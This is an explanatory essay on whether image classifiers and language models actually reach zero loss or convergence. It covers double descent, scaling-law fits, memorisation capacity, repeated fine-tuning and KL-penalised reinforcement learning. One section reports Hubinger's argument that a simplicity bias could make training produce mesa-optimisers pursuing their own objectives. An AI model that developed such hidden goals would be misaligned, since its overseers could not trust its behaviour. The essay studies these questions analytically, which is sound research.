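A network's ability to fit its training data depends on how it is trained as well as on its size. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it gets roughly zero training error, loosely taken to mean an error rate of up to 10%. Longer training increases effective model complexity. The interpolation threshold is the point where it equals the size of the training set, so the procedure can only just fit the data.

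"Deep Double Descent" trained image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs each, after giving 15% of the training pictures wrong labels. As width increased, the error on new pictures fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the width at which the networks can just barely fit all their training data), and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained the peak in the Alignment Newsletter with a small example. Suppose the true rule is to add two inputs, so the correct weights are (1, 1), but the training targets contain noise. The inputs (−1, 3) should give 2 but have a target of 3, and the inputs (0, 1) should give 1 but have a target of 0. The only weights that fit both examples perfectly are (−3, 0), which are far from the correct ones.

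Having either less or more data would help:

- With only the first example, infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest, (−0.3, 0.9), which is much closer to the truth.
- Adding two correct examples, (1, 0) with a target of 1 and (1, 1) with a target of 2, leaves no pair that fits all four. The best compromise is about (0.76, 1.14), which is closer still, and its training loss is above zero.

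At the interpolation threshold, a model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, noise included. It can do this in only one way, whereas a larger model has many, and inductive bias can favour one that does little harm to predictions on other inputs.

Label noise makes the peak higher and moves it towards larger models, because noisy labels are harder to fit. With clean labels on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran and colleagues found only a plateau in the error, which grew into a peak as they added noise. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, they found a peak even with clean labels. They therefore think that noise is a stand-in for any mismatch between the data and what the model can easily represent, rather than the fundamental cause of the peak. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the same effects of noise and finds that a peak at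 the threshold does not always appear.

The same rise and fall can happen during a single training run. With noisy labels, a large network's error on new pictures first falls, then rises as its training error approaches zero, and then falls again. For a medium-sized network that can barely fit the data by the end of training, the error doesn't fall a second time, so stopping early gives the best result.

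More recent work makes double descent look less mysterious and less relevant to ordinary training. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before its recent rediscovery and reproduces it in a linear model. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent should not be expected when models are trained with early stopping and stochastic gradient descent. That may be why it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

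### Does inductive bias decide among perfect fits?

In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that double descent shows inductive bias still matters as models and datasets grow, which he took as a lesson for AI safety. He had heard people conclude the opposite because, in Bayesian reasoning, enough data will outweigh almost any prior. Past the interpolation threshold, every model already has zero training error, so he concluded that larger models must do better on new data because of inductive bias, not because they get more training examples right.

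He then argued that if the inductive bias of gradient descent is roughly a bias towards simplicity, then among models with zero training error, the larger ones are simpler, even though they have more weights. He expects mesa-optimisers, which search for ways to achieve an objective, to be simple and compressed, so a bias towards simplicity could make training more likely to produce them.

A commenter called samsamoa objected that double descent appears only when training goes on far longer than necessary. The commenter argued that developers use early stopping "in all realistic settings" and that performance then improves steadily with size, so studying the point where models reach zero loss would give confusing results. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak, but thought double descent still showed that bigger models have better inductive biases. The commenter replied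 that fit and inductive bias probably both improve smoothly over the whole range of sizes, with no sharp change from one to the other.

The experiments mostly support the objection about the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues say that many of their effects often disappear when training stops at the best point, although a peak remained in one case, on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. But stopping early doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues found that it might help on ImageNet but didn't on CIFAR-10, where a developer could reasonably train until the network makes no mistakes on the training data.

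Hubinger's main point doesn't depend on the peak. The random-label experiments show that a network that can memorise arbitrary labels still generalises when trained on true ones, so something other than fit must favour the solutions that generalise. But two networks with zero training error can still differ in training cross-entropy, so part of a larger network's advantage could come from fitting the data more closely.

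The step from inductive bias to simplicity is weaker. Another commenter, John Maxwell, pointed out that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe, and that a function can be one without the other. A tall square wave takes only a few words to describe but has abrupt jumps. The argument about mesa-optimisers depends on a bias towards short descriptions, while gradient descent may favour smoothness. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* gives Hubinger some support by finding that larger models in the second descent fit about equally well but can be more compressible.

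Shah doubted that any of this would apply to powerful AI systems. He expected them to have more data than they could fit, and noted that the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, still underfitted its data.

### What training changes after the loss is near zero

A network can keep changing long after its loss has become negligible. In the CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, the training error was 0.07% after 400 epochs. Between then and epoch 4,000, the error on held-out pictures fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, held-out error can fall, rise, and then fall again to below its first low point. In grokking, a more extreme form of delayed generalisation, a small network memorises the examples of an algorithmic task and only much later starts to get new ones right.

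Shah found the second fall during training hard to explain, because the network would first have to memorise the noise in one way and then move to a less harmful way. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes a process that can make a similar change. In a large network, the weights that fit the data perfectly form a connected surface, at least locally. Random noise in the training steps can make the weights drift slowly along this surface towards flatter places, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

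A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how this works. It outputs the product *uv*, and the target is 1. Both (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) fit perfectly, but (1, 1) is the flattest solution. With squared error, each step subtracts *ηrv* from *u* and *ηru* from *v*, where *η* is the step size and *r* is the current error. Each step therefore shrinks *u*² − *v*² to exactly 1 − *η*²*r*² times its previous value.

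With a fixed target, *r* soon goes to zero and the weights stop wherever they first fit the data. If we instead add fresh noise of +1 or −1 to the target at every step, *r*² stays near 1, and with a step size of 0.01 the difference shrinks by about one part in ten thousand per step. After some tens of thousands of steps, the weights are close to (1, 1). They drift there only because the noise keeps the model from settling at zero error.

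In this example the drift doesn't change the model's output, but in other models it changes what the model has learned. Li and colleagues studied a problem with *d* possible inputs, of which only *κ* matter. Gradient descent that starts from large weights needs a number of examples proportional to *d* to find the right rule. Adding label noise reduces this to a multiple of *κ* ln *d*, whatever the starting point. If 10 of 10,000 inputs matter, *κ* ln *d* is about 92.

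This result requires an extremely small step size *η* and on the order of 1/*η*² steps. It also requires noise that is redrawn at every step, whereas the double descent experiments kept the wrong labels fixed. It does not cover Adam, the optimiser that Nakkiran and colleagues used for many of their networks. Still, it shows that two models with the same negligible loss can behave differently just because one trained for longer.

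### Holding the loss above zero on purpose

Flooding, Ishida and colleagues' method of keeping the training loss near a positive flood level, also keeps the weights moving after the network has fitted the data. Its alternating uphill and downhill steps don't quite cancel. To a first approximation, a downhill step followed by an equal uphill step shifts the weights slightly in a direction that shrinks the gradient. Ishida and colleagues expected the weights to drift into flatter regions, and their plots show the loss on new data becoming lower and flatter during flooding.

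The gains were largest when many labels were wrong. In one artificial task with 100 training examples, 10% of them mislabelled, flooding raised accuracy on new data from 78.4% to 83.6%, while early stopping alone gave 81.1%. The best flood level also rose with the share of wrong labels, averaging 0.17 when 1% were wrong and 0.32 when 10% were.

On standard image datasets with their original labels, the accuracy gains from flooding were mostly under one percentage point. The largest was on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, from 88.1% to 89.6%. On CIFAR-100 without augmentation, flooding slightly lowered accuracy. At the flood levels that worked best on held-out data, the networks often still classified every training example correctly.

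## How far from zero loss are language models after pretraining?

Image classifiers can get close to zero loss because developers train them many times over on a small set of labelled pictures. Language models start with pretraining, which is very different. Developers split a huge collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is the average cross-entropy per token. For large models it ends up at about 2 nats, which is the loss a model would have if it gave every correct token a probability of about 0.14.

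Most of that loss would remain for any predictor, because the start of a sentence rarely determines the next word. A network could still get below this floor on its training text by memorising it. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues point out in *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) that many contexts occur only once in the training data, so a large enough network could learn what follows each of them. But the text contains far more information than the network can store. Baron, Berman and colleagues also explain in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) that developers rarely make more than one pass through the data, because compute is the bottleneck. In a single pass, the program measures the loss on each batch before training on it, so the training loss also estimates the loss on fresh text.

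### A formula for the pretraining loss

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It also fitted a formula to the final losses of several hundred training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. The original fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *a* = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and *b* = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the three terms are about 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16 nats per token.

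Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and found that this formula did not fit them. One cause was that the optimiser used to fit the constants had itself stopped before convergence. Another was that the paper had rounded the constants too much. The reported confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow: intervals that tight would have needed over 600,000 experiments, and there were probably fewer than 500. The corrected constants are roughly *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *a* = 0.35, *B* = 2,085 and *b* = 0.37. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to C4, a different collection of web text. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training set, the three fits give, in nats per token:

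| Fit | Irreducible loss | Limited size | Limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| C4 (2023) | 1.87 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.02 |

(The totals come from the unrounded terms.) The correction halves the loss attributed to limited text and raises the floor. In all three fits, the floor makes up between 87% and 92% of the loss, so even a perfect predictor's loss would be far from zero.

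The excess loss is small, but removing it takes a lot of compute. With the corrected constants, halving the second term takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the third takes nearly seven times as much text. Since compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, halving the excess loss takes about fifty times the compute.

The floor, *E*, is the least certain number in the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the formula's method of dividing compute between model size and training text holds up well. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's loss predictions get worse the further they go beyond the runs it was fitted to. *E* is the most extreme extrapolation, since it is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model trained on infinite data.

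### How close the best models come to the floor

Models split text into tokens differently, so their losses are easier to compare per byte than per token. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo estimated the floor in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) by extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models. For educational web text with at most 512 bytes of context, they estimated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte (a bit is 0.693 nats). The best model they measured in that setting, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte.

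On these numbers, 93% of the best model's loss is irreducible. The remaining 0.044 bits per byte adds up to 44 bits over a 1,000-byte passage, so an ideal predictor would typically give the passage about 20 trillion times as much probability as Kimi-K2-Base does.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made a second estimate of the floor, using web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. They fitted curves of loss against size for five groups of models, assuming one shared floor. The best fit put the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, but anything from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted almost as well. They lowered the top of that range to 0.334, the loss DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already achieved, because the floor cannot be higher than a loss some model has reached. The best model's excess loss could therefore be almost nothing or more than a fifth of its total loss. They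 call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results.

The floor also depends on how much context the predictor has. A name on page 200 of a novel may be easy to predict from page 10 but impossible to predict from the previous paragraph alone. An estimate of the floor made with 512 bytes of context is therefore too high for a model with the whole book in its context.

Arguments about which model training finds depend partly on what causes the remaining excess loss. Most of it seems to come from models failing to use information in the context, rather than from bad confidence levels, such as giving 90% to tokens that turn up 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a simple correction to the confidence of 45 public models, and it never lowered the loss by more than 0.05%. More flexible corrections also gained little. Models trained in the same way share much of this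 failure to use context. For example, three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte on the recent web pages, and pooling their predictions lowered it only to 0.435.

### Models that reach the floor

For artificial languages, researchers can calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) generated sentences from a random grammar and trained networks to fill in missing words. The lowest possible loss was 3.196 nats, and a network with 235 million parameters reached 3.204. The researchers note that models trained on real text typically stay above the lowest possible loss because their size and training time are limited.

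Models whose loss is close to the minimum must all give almost the same predictions, but they can still work differently inside. Liu and colleagues compared the ordinary network with a second one, with a loss of 3.206, that they had deliberately trained to be less useful for other tasks. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representations to identify parts of the grammar. On one task, the classifier was right 49% of the time with the ordinary network and 42% with the second. It was right only 40% of the time with a lookup table that stored the true probabilities and so had the lowest possible loss.

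When several models reach the lowest possible loss, inductive bias determines which one training finds, as it does with perfect fits on image data. This effect may even be easier to produce with text. The drift towards flatter solutions that Li and colleagues analysed needed fresh label noise at every step, but text is unpredictable enough to provide that noise. Liu and colleagues proved that ordinary stochastic gradient descent drifts in this way on a language-modelling loss. In their experiments, performance on other tasks kept improving after the pretraining loss had levelled off.

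### Why efficient training stops before convergence

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that training a language model to convergence wastes compute. It is better to train a larger model and stop well before it converges. Their formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters after *S* training steps, given unlimited text, is

*L* = (*N*c/*N*)^0.076 + (*S*c/*S*)^0.76,

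with *N*c = 8.8 × 10¹³ and *S*c = 2,100. The first term is the loss that the model would reach if training went on forever, and the second is the cost of stopping. (The formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of one in their data, but expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero.)

At a fixed batch size, compute is proportional to *N* × *S*. The best stopping point then follows in three steps:

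1. Making the model 1% larger and the run 1% shorter leaves the compute unchanged.
2. This lowers the first term by 0.076% of its value and raises the second by 0.76% of its value.
3. The two effects cancel when the first term is ten times the second, so the best place to stop is where the loss is 10% above its converged level.

A model with 100 million parameters would converge to a loss of 2.83 nats. The efficient point to stop training is at a loss of 3.11, after about 11,000 steps. Getting within 1% of the converged loss, to 2.86, takes about 229,000 steps and twenty times as much compute. The same compute could instead train a model sixteen times larger to a loss of 2.53, in about a third more steps than the 11,000-step run.

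According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of many training runs instead of from converged runs, which biased their advice towards larger models trained for fewer steps. Chinchilla's developers recommended training on about 20 tokens for each parameter, whereas earlier models such as GPT-3 had received only one or two.

Under the newer advice, training still stops before convergence. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a given amount of compute yields the lowest loss when limited model size and limited text add about equal amounts to the loss. Chinchilla is close to this balance, and its loss is about 4% above what a model of the same size would reach with unlimited text.

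Developers now often train small models for much longer than this, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of around 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.17 + 0.03, or about 2.02 nats. That is less than 2% above the model's own converged loss, a smaller gap than Chinchilla's, but the model is further from the floor than Chinchilla because it is smaller. Longer training can therefore satisfy an assumption of convergence without satisfying an assumption of zero excess loss.

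### Why memorisation cannot close the gap

A model can lower its training loss below the floor only by memorising. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a language model can store by training models of different sizes on random data, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorising it. As the datasets grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

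At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits. If the lowest achievable loss on text is 1.82 nats (2.6 bits) per token, a perfect predictor would still have a total loss of 39 trillion bits over 15 trillion tokens. The model could store 0.07% of this. That is enough to memorise about 11 billion tokens word for word, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.002 bits per token. Storing all 39 trillion bits would take a model with about 11 trillion parameters.

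The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in similar tests on another family of models, though it treats this as an amount achieved, not an upper limit. At the lower figure, memorisation could reduce the loss even less. The conclusion for the 8-billion-parameter model would reverse only if the true capacity were more than a thousand times what Morris and colleagues measured.

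Memorisation also takes up capacity that a model could use to learn general patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise until their capacity is full, and that as the dataset grows beyond this point, they memorise less and generalise more. The image classifiers in the random-label experiments were below this point, because they had more than a million weights to store 50,000 labels of about 3.3 bits each, or less than 0.2 bits per weight.

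### Training on the same text many times

Developers may run out of new text for pretraining. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by 3% while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. Baron and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text in 2026. Developers who run out can train on the same text repeatedly, which makes pretraining more like image classification.

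Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on sets of 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, the loss on held-out text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their lowest held-out loss after fewer passes.

Kim and colleagues saw the same with 200 million tokens and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Too many passes made the held-out loss worse, and so did too many parameters. The largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even after they tuned the number of passes for each. A model with 300 million parameters could store about twice what it would need to memorise this dataset by the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, but a little under half by the estimate of 0.8 bits.

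Researchers disagree about how to extend the Chinchilla formula to repeated text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* treated repeated tokens as worth less than fresh ones, but never as harmful. Kim and colleagues point out that this contradicts their own results, and that the earlier paper's fit excluded most of the overfitted runs. Baron and colleagues found that a newer version of the formula matched their runs best. It adds a penalty that is zero for a single pass, grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of distinct text increases.

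Repeating text because fresh text is scarce would not by itself bring the training loss near zero. Suppose developers keep Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens of text per parameter and repeat that text as often as they like. If a model memorises 3.6 bits per parameter, memorisation can lower its training loss by at most 0.18 bits per token, or about 0.12 nats, for example from 1.97 nats to about 1.85. To get close to zero, the model would need nearly as many parameters as there are tokens in the text.

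Developers might well build such models if compute keeps growing faster than text, but they would have good reasons to keep the models from fitting the data perfectly. Kim and colleagues got much better results by raising weight decay to about thirty times the usual value. Held-out loss then fell steadily as the models grew, up to the largest size they tried, with only 8 to 16 passes through the text. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. Yang and colleagues also found that averaging reduces the late rise in held-out loss, because separately trained models overfit in partly different ways. Averaging four of their models beat a single model of twice the width, trained with the same compute, by 0.16 nats per token.

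If pretraining moves to repeated text, the training loss will stop being a good estimate of the loss on fresh text. Anyone making a safety argument that assumes a low pretraining loss would then have to specify whether they mean the loss on the training text or on fresh text.

### How a loss curve slows down

A plot of pretraining loss usually drops steeply at first and then becomes almost flat, which makes it look as though the model has learned nearly all it can. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, call the sudden slowdown loss deceleration. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve looks like two straight lines joined at a bend. After the bend, the loss at step *T* is approximately

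*L*(*T*) = *L*d × (*t*d/*T*)^*r*,

where *t*d is the step at which the bend occurs, *L*d is the loss there, and *r* is the rate of improvement afterwards.

In their smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the bend came at a loss of 4.05 and *r* was 0.013. After that, each doubling of the number of steps lowers the loss by only 0.9%. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the bend came after about 4,600 steps at a loss of 2.64, and *r* was 0.053, so each doubling lowers the loss by 3.6%. The run continued for more than a hundred times as many steps and ended at a loss of 2.03. Mistaking the bend for convergence would have meant missing an improvement of 0.6 nats, several times Chinchilla's entire excess loss.

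Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to what they call zero-sum learning, in which an update that helps the model predict some tokens makes it worse at predicting others. They measure how much these changes in loss cancel out. If one token's loss falls by 0.5 and another's rises by 0.4, the total movement is 0.9 but the net improvement is 0.1, so 89% of the movement cancels. In their experiments, this share rose from about 50% to 95% around the bend, which by itself makes learning ten times slower. The changes in individual losses also got smaller, but only by a factor of 1.5.

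A language model's training slows down because the gradients from individual examples point in opposing directions, even though each remains large. In a classifier that fits its data perfectly, the steps shrink because every example's loss is close to zero and has almost no gradient left. Some conflict between a language model's gradients must remain even at the lowest achievable loss, because the same context can have different continuations. But larger models slow down at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards, so part of the conflict comes from the model's limited size.

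### How unfinished training can look converged

Stopping rules can also give a false impression of convergence. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained small language models on Wikipedia and treated a run as converged when early stopping ended it. Several runs ended with a higher loss than predicted by the trend across other model sizes. When they made the stopping rule wait longer for an improvement, the loss fell significantly further and settled at the predicted value. They conclude that "trained until convergence" has no clear meaning unless researchers state their stopping rule.

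The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also flatten the loss curve. Developers usually lower it during a run, and Kaplan and colleagues lowered it to zero. As it approaches zero, the weights stop changing, even if the loss could still fall.

The earlier classifier with a single weight *w* shows the size of this effect. Its loss is about 1/*e*^*w*, and each step adds roughly the step size to *e*^*w*. Suppose the step size falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 1,000 steps:

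- The step sizes add up to 500, so the final loss is about 1/500, or 0.002.
- The last 100 steps add only 5 to that total, so the loss falls by just 1% during them. With a constant step size it would have fallen by 10%.
- If training then resumes with a step size of 1, another 1,000 steps raise *e*^*w* to about 1,500 and cut the loss to a third of its apparent final value.

Real training is noisier, and lowering the learning rate also helps there, because smaller steps let the weights settle instead of jumping around a low point. A researcher therefore cannot simply compare a model from the middle of a run with one from the end. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their own small models, they kept the learning rate constant for the main run. For each measurement, they copied the model and lowered the learning rate to zero on the copy alone, then continued the main run at the full learning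 rate. Each copy had a complete training schedule, but none marked the point at which the main run had nothing left to learn.

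## Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning run to convergence?

Developers do most of the work of teaching a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and answer honestly in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come after pretraining. So a safety argument that assumes zero loss is usually about post-training, even if its author doesn't say so.

Post-training has often used so little compute that developers could have run it for longer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Pretraining had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. Fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together added less than 2%. OpenAI had reasons other than compute for stopping, and they differed between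 the two stages.

### How often developers repeat fine-tuning data

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model on example answers. The loss is the same per-token cross-entropy as in pretraining, but it is usually computed only on the answer tokens. The datasets are much smaller, so developers can go through them several times.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on answers to about 13,000 prompts, going through the data 16 times. The loss on held-out answers started to rise after the first pass, but they kept training because further passes improved the model's answers according to both human raters and a model trained to predict their ratings.

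Held-out loss and quality can diverge like this because the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to one person's wording. Suppose there are ten equally good ways to answer a question. A model that always gives the same one answers well, but its loss is very high whenever the held-out answer is one of the other nine.

The number of passes over the fine-tuning data varies among more recent models. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, list two or three passes for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and 15 for LIMO, which used a curated set of reasoning examples. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the nonprofit institute Ai2 fine-tuned its open reasoning models on about 2.27 million examples, some 90,000 of them about safety, and stopped after two passes to avoid overfitting.

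### Fine-tuning until the model has memorised the data

Fine-tuning can reach an almost perfect fit. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They kept the number of training steps at 51,200, so that more passes meant fewer distinct examples, then tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions:

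| Passes | Distinct examples | Training tokens predicted correctly | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% |

After 32 passes over the training data, the model's top-ranked token was correct at every position in the sample checked, so training error on that sample was zero. The training loss approached zero, while the loss on held-out solutions rose substantially.

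The model had far more capacity than it needed for this. None of the solutions was longer than 10,000 tokens, so 400 of them contain at most 4 million tokens. At the earlier estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store over 6,000 bits for each of those tokens.

Kopiczko and colleagues do not know why memorising helped, though part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers. Those trained for one pass finished only 24% of the time, compared with 89% for those trained for 32 passes, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. More training eventually hurt a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which did best after eight passes, scoring 29.1%, and had fallen to 12.4% after 128.

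They also trained a model on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. After 16 passes through the data, it scored 40.0% on one mathematics competition, compared with 37.3% for a model trained on correct solutions. So a model can fit flawed answers closely and still answer new questions correctly. This is only weak evidence against Christiano's worry that errors in the data favour a model that imitates humans. The wrong solutions were probably failures on hard problems, whereas he was concerned about errors that a model can predict.

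Other experiments favour stopping earlier. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge used four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. After about two passes, held-out loss began to rise, answer quality did not improve, and the models got worse at following general instructions. Adding more examples lowered the loss but did not make extra passes useful. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a small model on 100,000 examples for 1 to 32 passes. The model's scores on the kinds of problem it had trained on levelled off at about eight passes, but its scores on other kinds peaked at two to four and then fell.

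### Stopping fine-tuning early to help reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning comes next, developers have another reason to stop fine-tuning early. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made 16 passes over the fine-tuning data for the version of InstructGPT that they only fine-tuned. They made just two for the version that went on to reinforcement learning, and mixed in some pretraining text.

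*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that extra passes over the fine-tuning data steadily improve a model's scores right after fine-tuning but reduce its gains from reinforcement learning. The model that scores best after fine-tuning is usually not the best after reinforcement learning. A rising held-out loss during fine-tuning was a good warning sign of smaller gains. *EvoLM* also found that these gains shrink with extra passes.

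*SignalReasoner* (2026) describes a model trained on the mathematics of wireless signals. During fine-tuning, its training loss fell from about 0.75 to 0.36, while its held-out loss reached a low of 0.684 and then rose to 0.71. Starting reinforcement learning from the final model gave noticeably worse results than starting from an earlier version. This is probably because reinforcement learning compares different attempts at the same task, and a model that has memorised its examples produces attempts that are too similar.

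### Reward models and disagreement among raters

For many tasks, such as writing a polite email, no program can check whether an answer is good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. It predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

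1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

and its loss is the cross-entropy of that prediction. A score difference of 1 means a predicted probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single pass over the data, because it quickly overfitted with more. Each rater ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, which gave 36 pairs for nine answers. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the model saw each answer up to eight times and overfitted within one pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs for a prompt at once.

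Disagreement among raters also puts a floor under the loss on fresh comparisons. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. How high the floor is depends on where the disagreements fall. If raters are interchangeable and choose independently, there are two extreme cases:

- **Every pair is equally contentious.** If a share *p* of raters prefers the more popular answer, two raters agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.726 when *p* is about 0.84. The best possible predictor is then right 84% of the time and has a loss of 0.45 nats.
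- **Raters agree completely on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.** The random pairs must then make up 55% of the total. The best possible predictor is right 72.6% of the time and has a loss of 0.55 × 0.693, or 0.38 nats.

Any mixture of these cases gives a loss floor between 0.38 and 0.45 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested correctly predicted 72.4% of new choices by the raters whose comparisons they were trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other raters. The models' accuracy may therefore have been close to the best possible or more than ten percentage points below it. A reward model that fitted its training comparisons perfectly would have memorised choices that another rater might well have reversed.

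### Why a converged model does not maximise reward

In the next stage, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to get high scores from the reward model, but subtracted a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model it started from, called the reference model. If π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to some prompt, and πref(*y*) is the reference model's probability, training maximises the average over the model's own answers of

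*r*(*y*) − *β* ln(π(*y*)/πref(*y*)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model for this objective follows in four steps:

1. Define a new model π\*(*y*) = πref(*y*) *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*, where the constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.
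2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = *β* ln(π\*(*y*)/πref(*y*)) + *β* ln *Z*.
3. Substituting this into the objective cancels πref and leaves *β* ln *Z* minus *β* times the KL divergence between π and π\*.
4. The first term is the same for every model, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best model.

Suppose *β* is 0.5, and the reference model gives answer A (reward 0) with probability 0.9 and answer B (reward 1) with probability 0.1. Then *e*^(1/0.5) is about 7.39, so the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.739 for B. The best model therefore gives B with probability 0.739/1.639, or about 45%.

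| Model | Probability of B | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Best under the penalty | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Always answers B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

A fully converged model would still give the worse answer more than half the time. More training would not help, because this mixture of better and worse answers scores best on the training objective.

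OpenAI used a much weaker penalty, with *β* = 0.02. In the same example, a reward difference of only 0.1 would then be enough to raise the probability of B to 94%. But even a weak penalty can matter for long answers. If the reference model gives each token of a 200-token answer half the probability of the corresponding token in a rival answer, the longer product makes the whole answer 2^200 times less likely. Its reward must be 2.8 points higher just to make the two equally likely. (The final version of InstructGPT also trained on pretraining text during this stage, so the formula describes it only approximately.)

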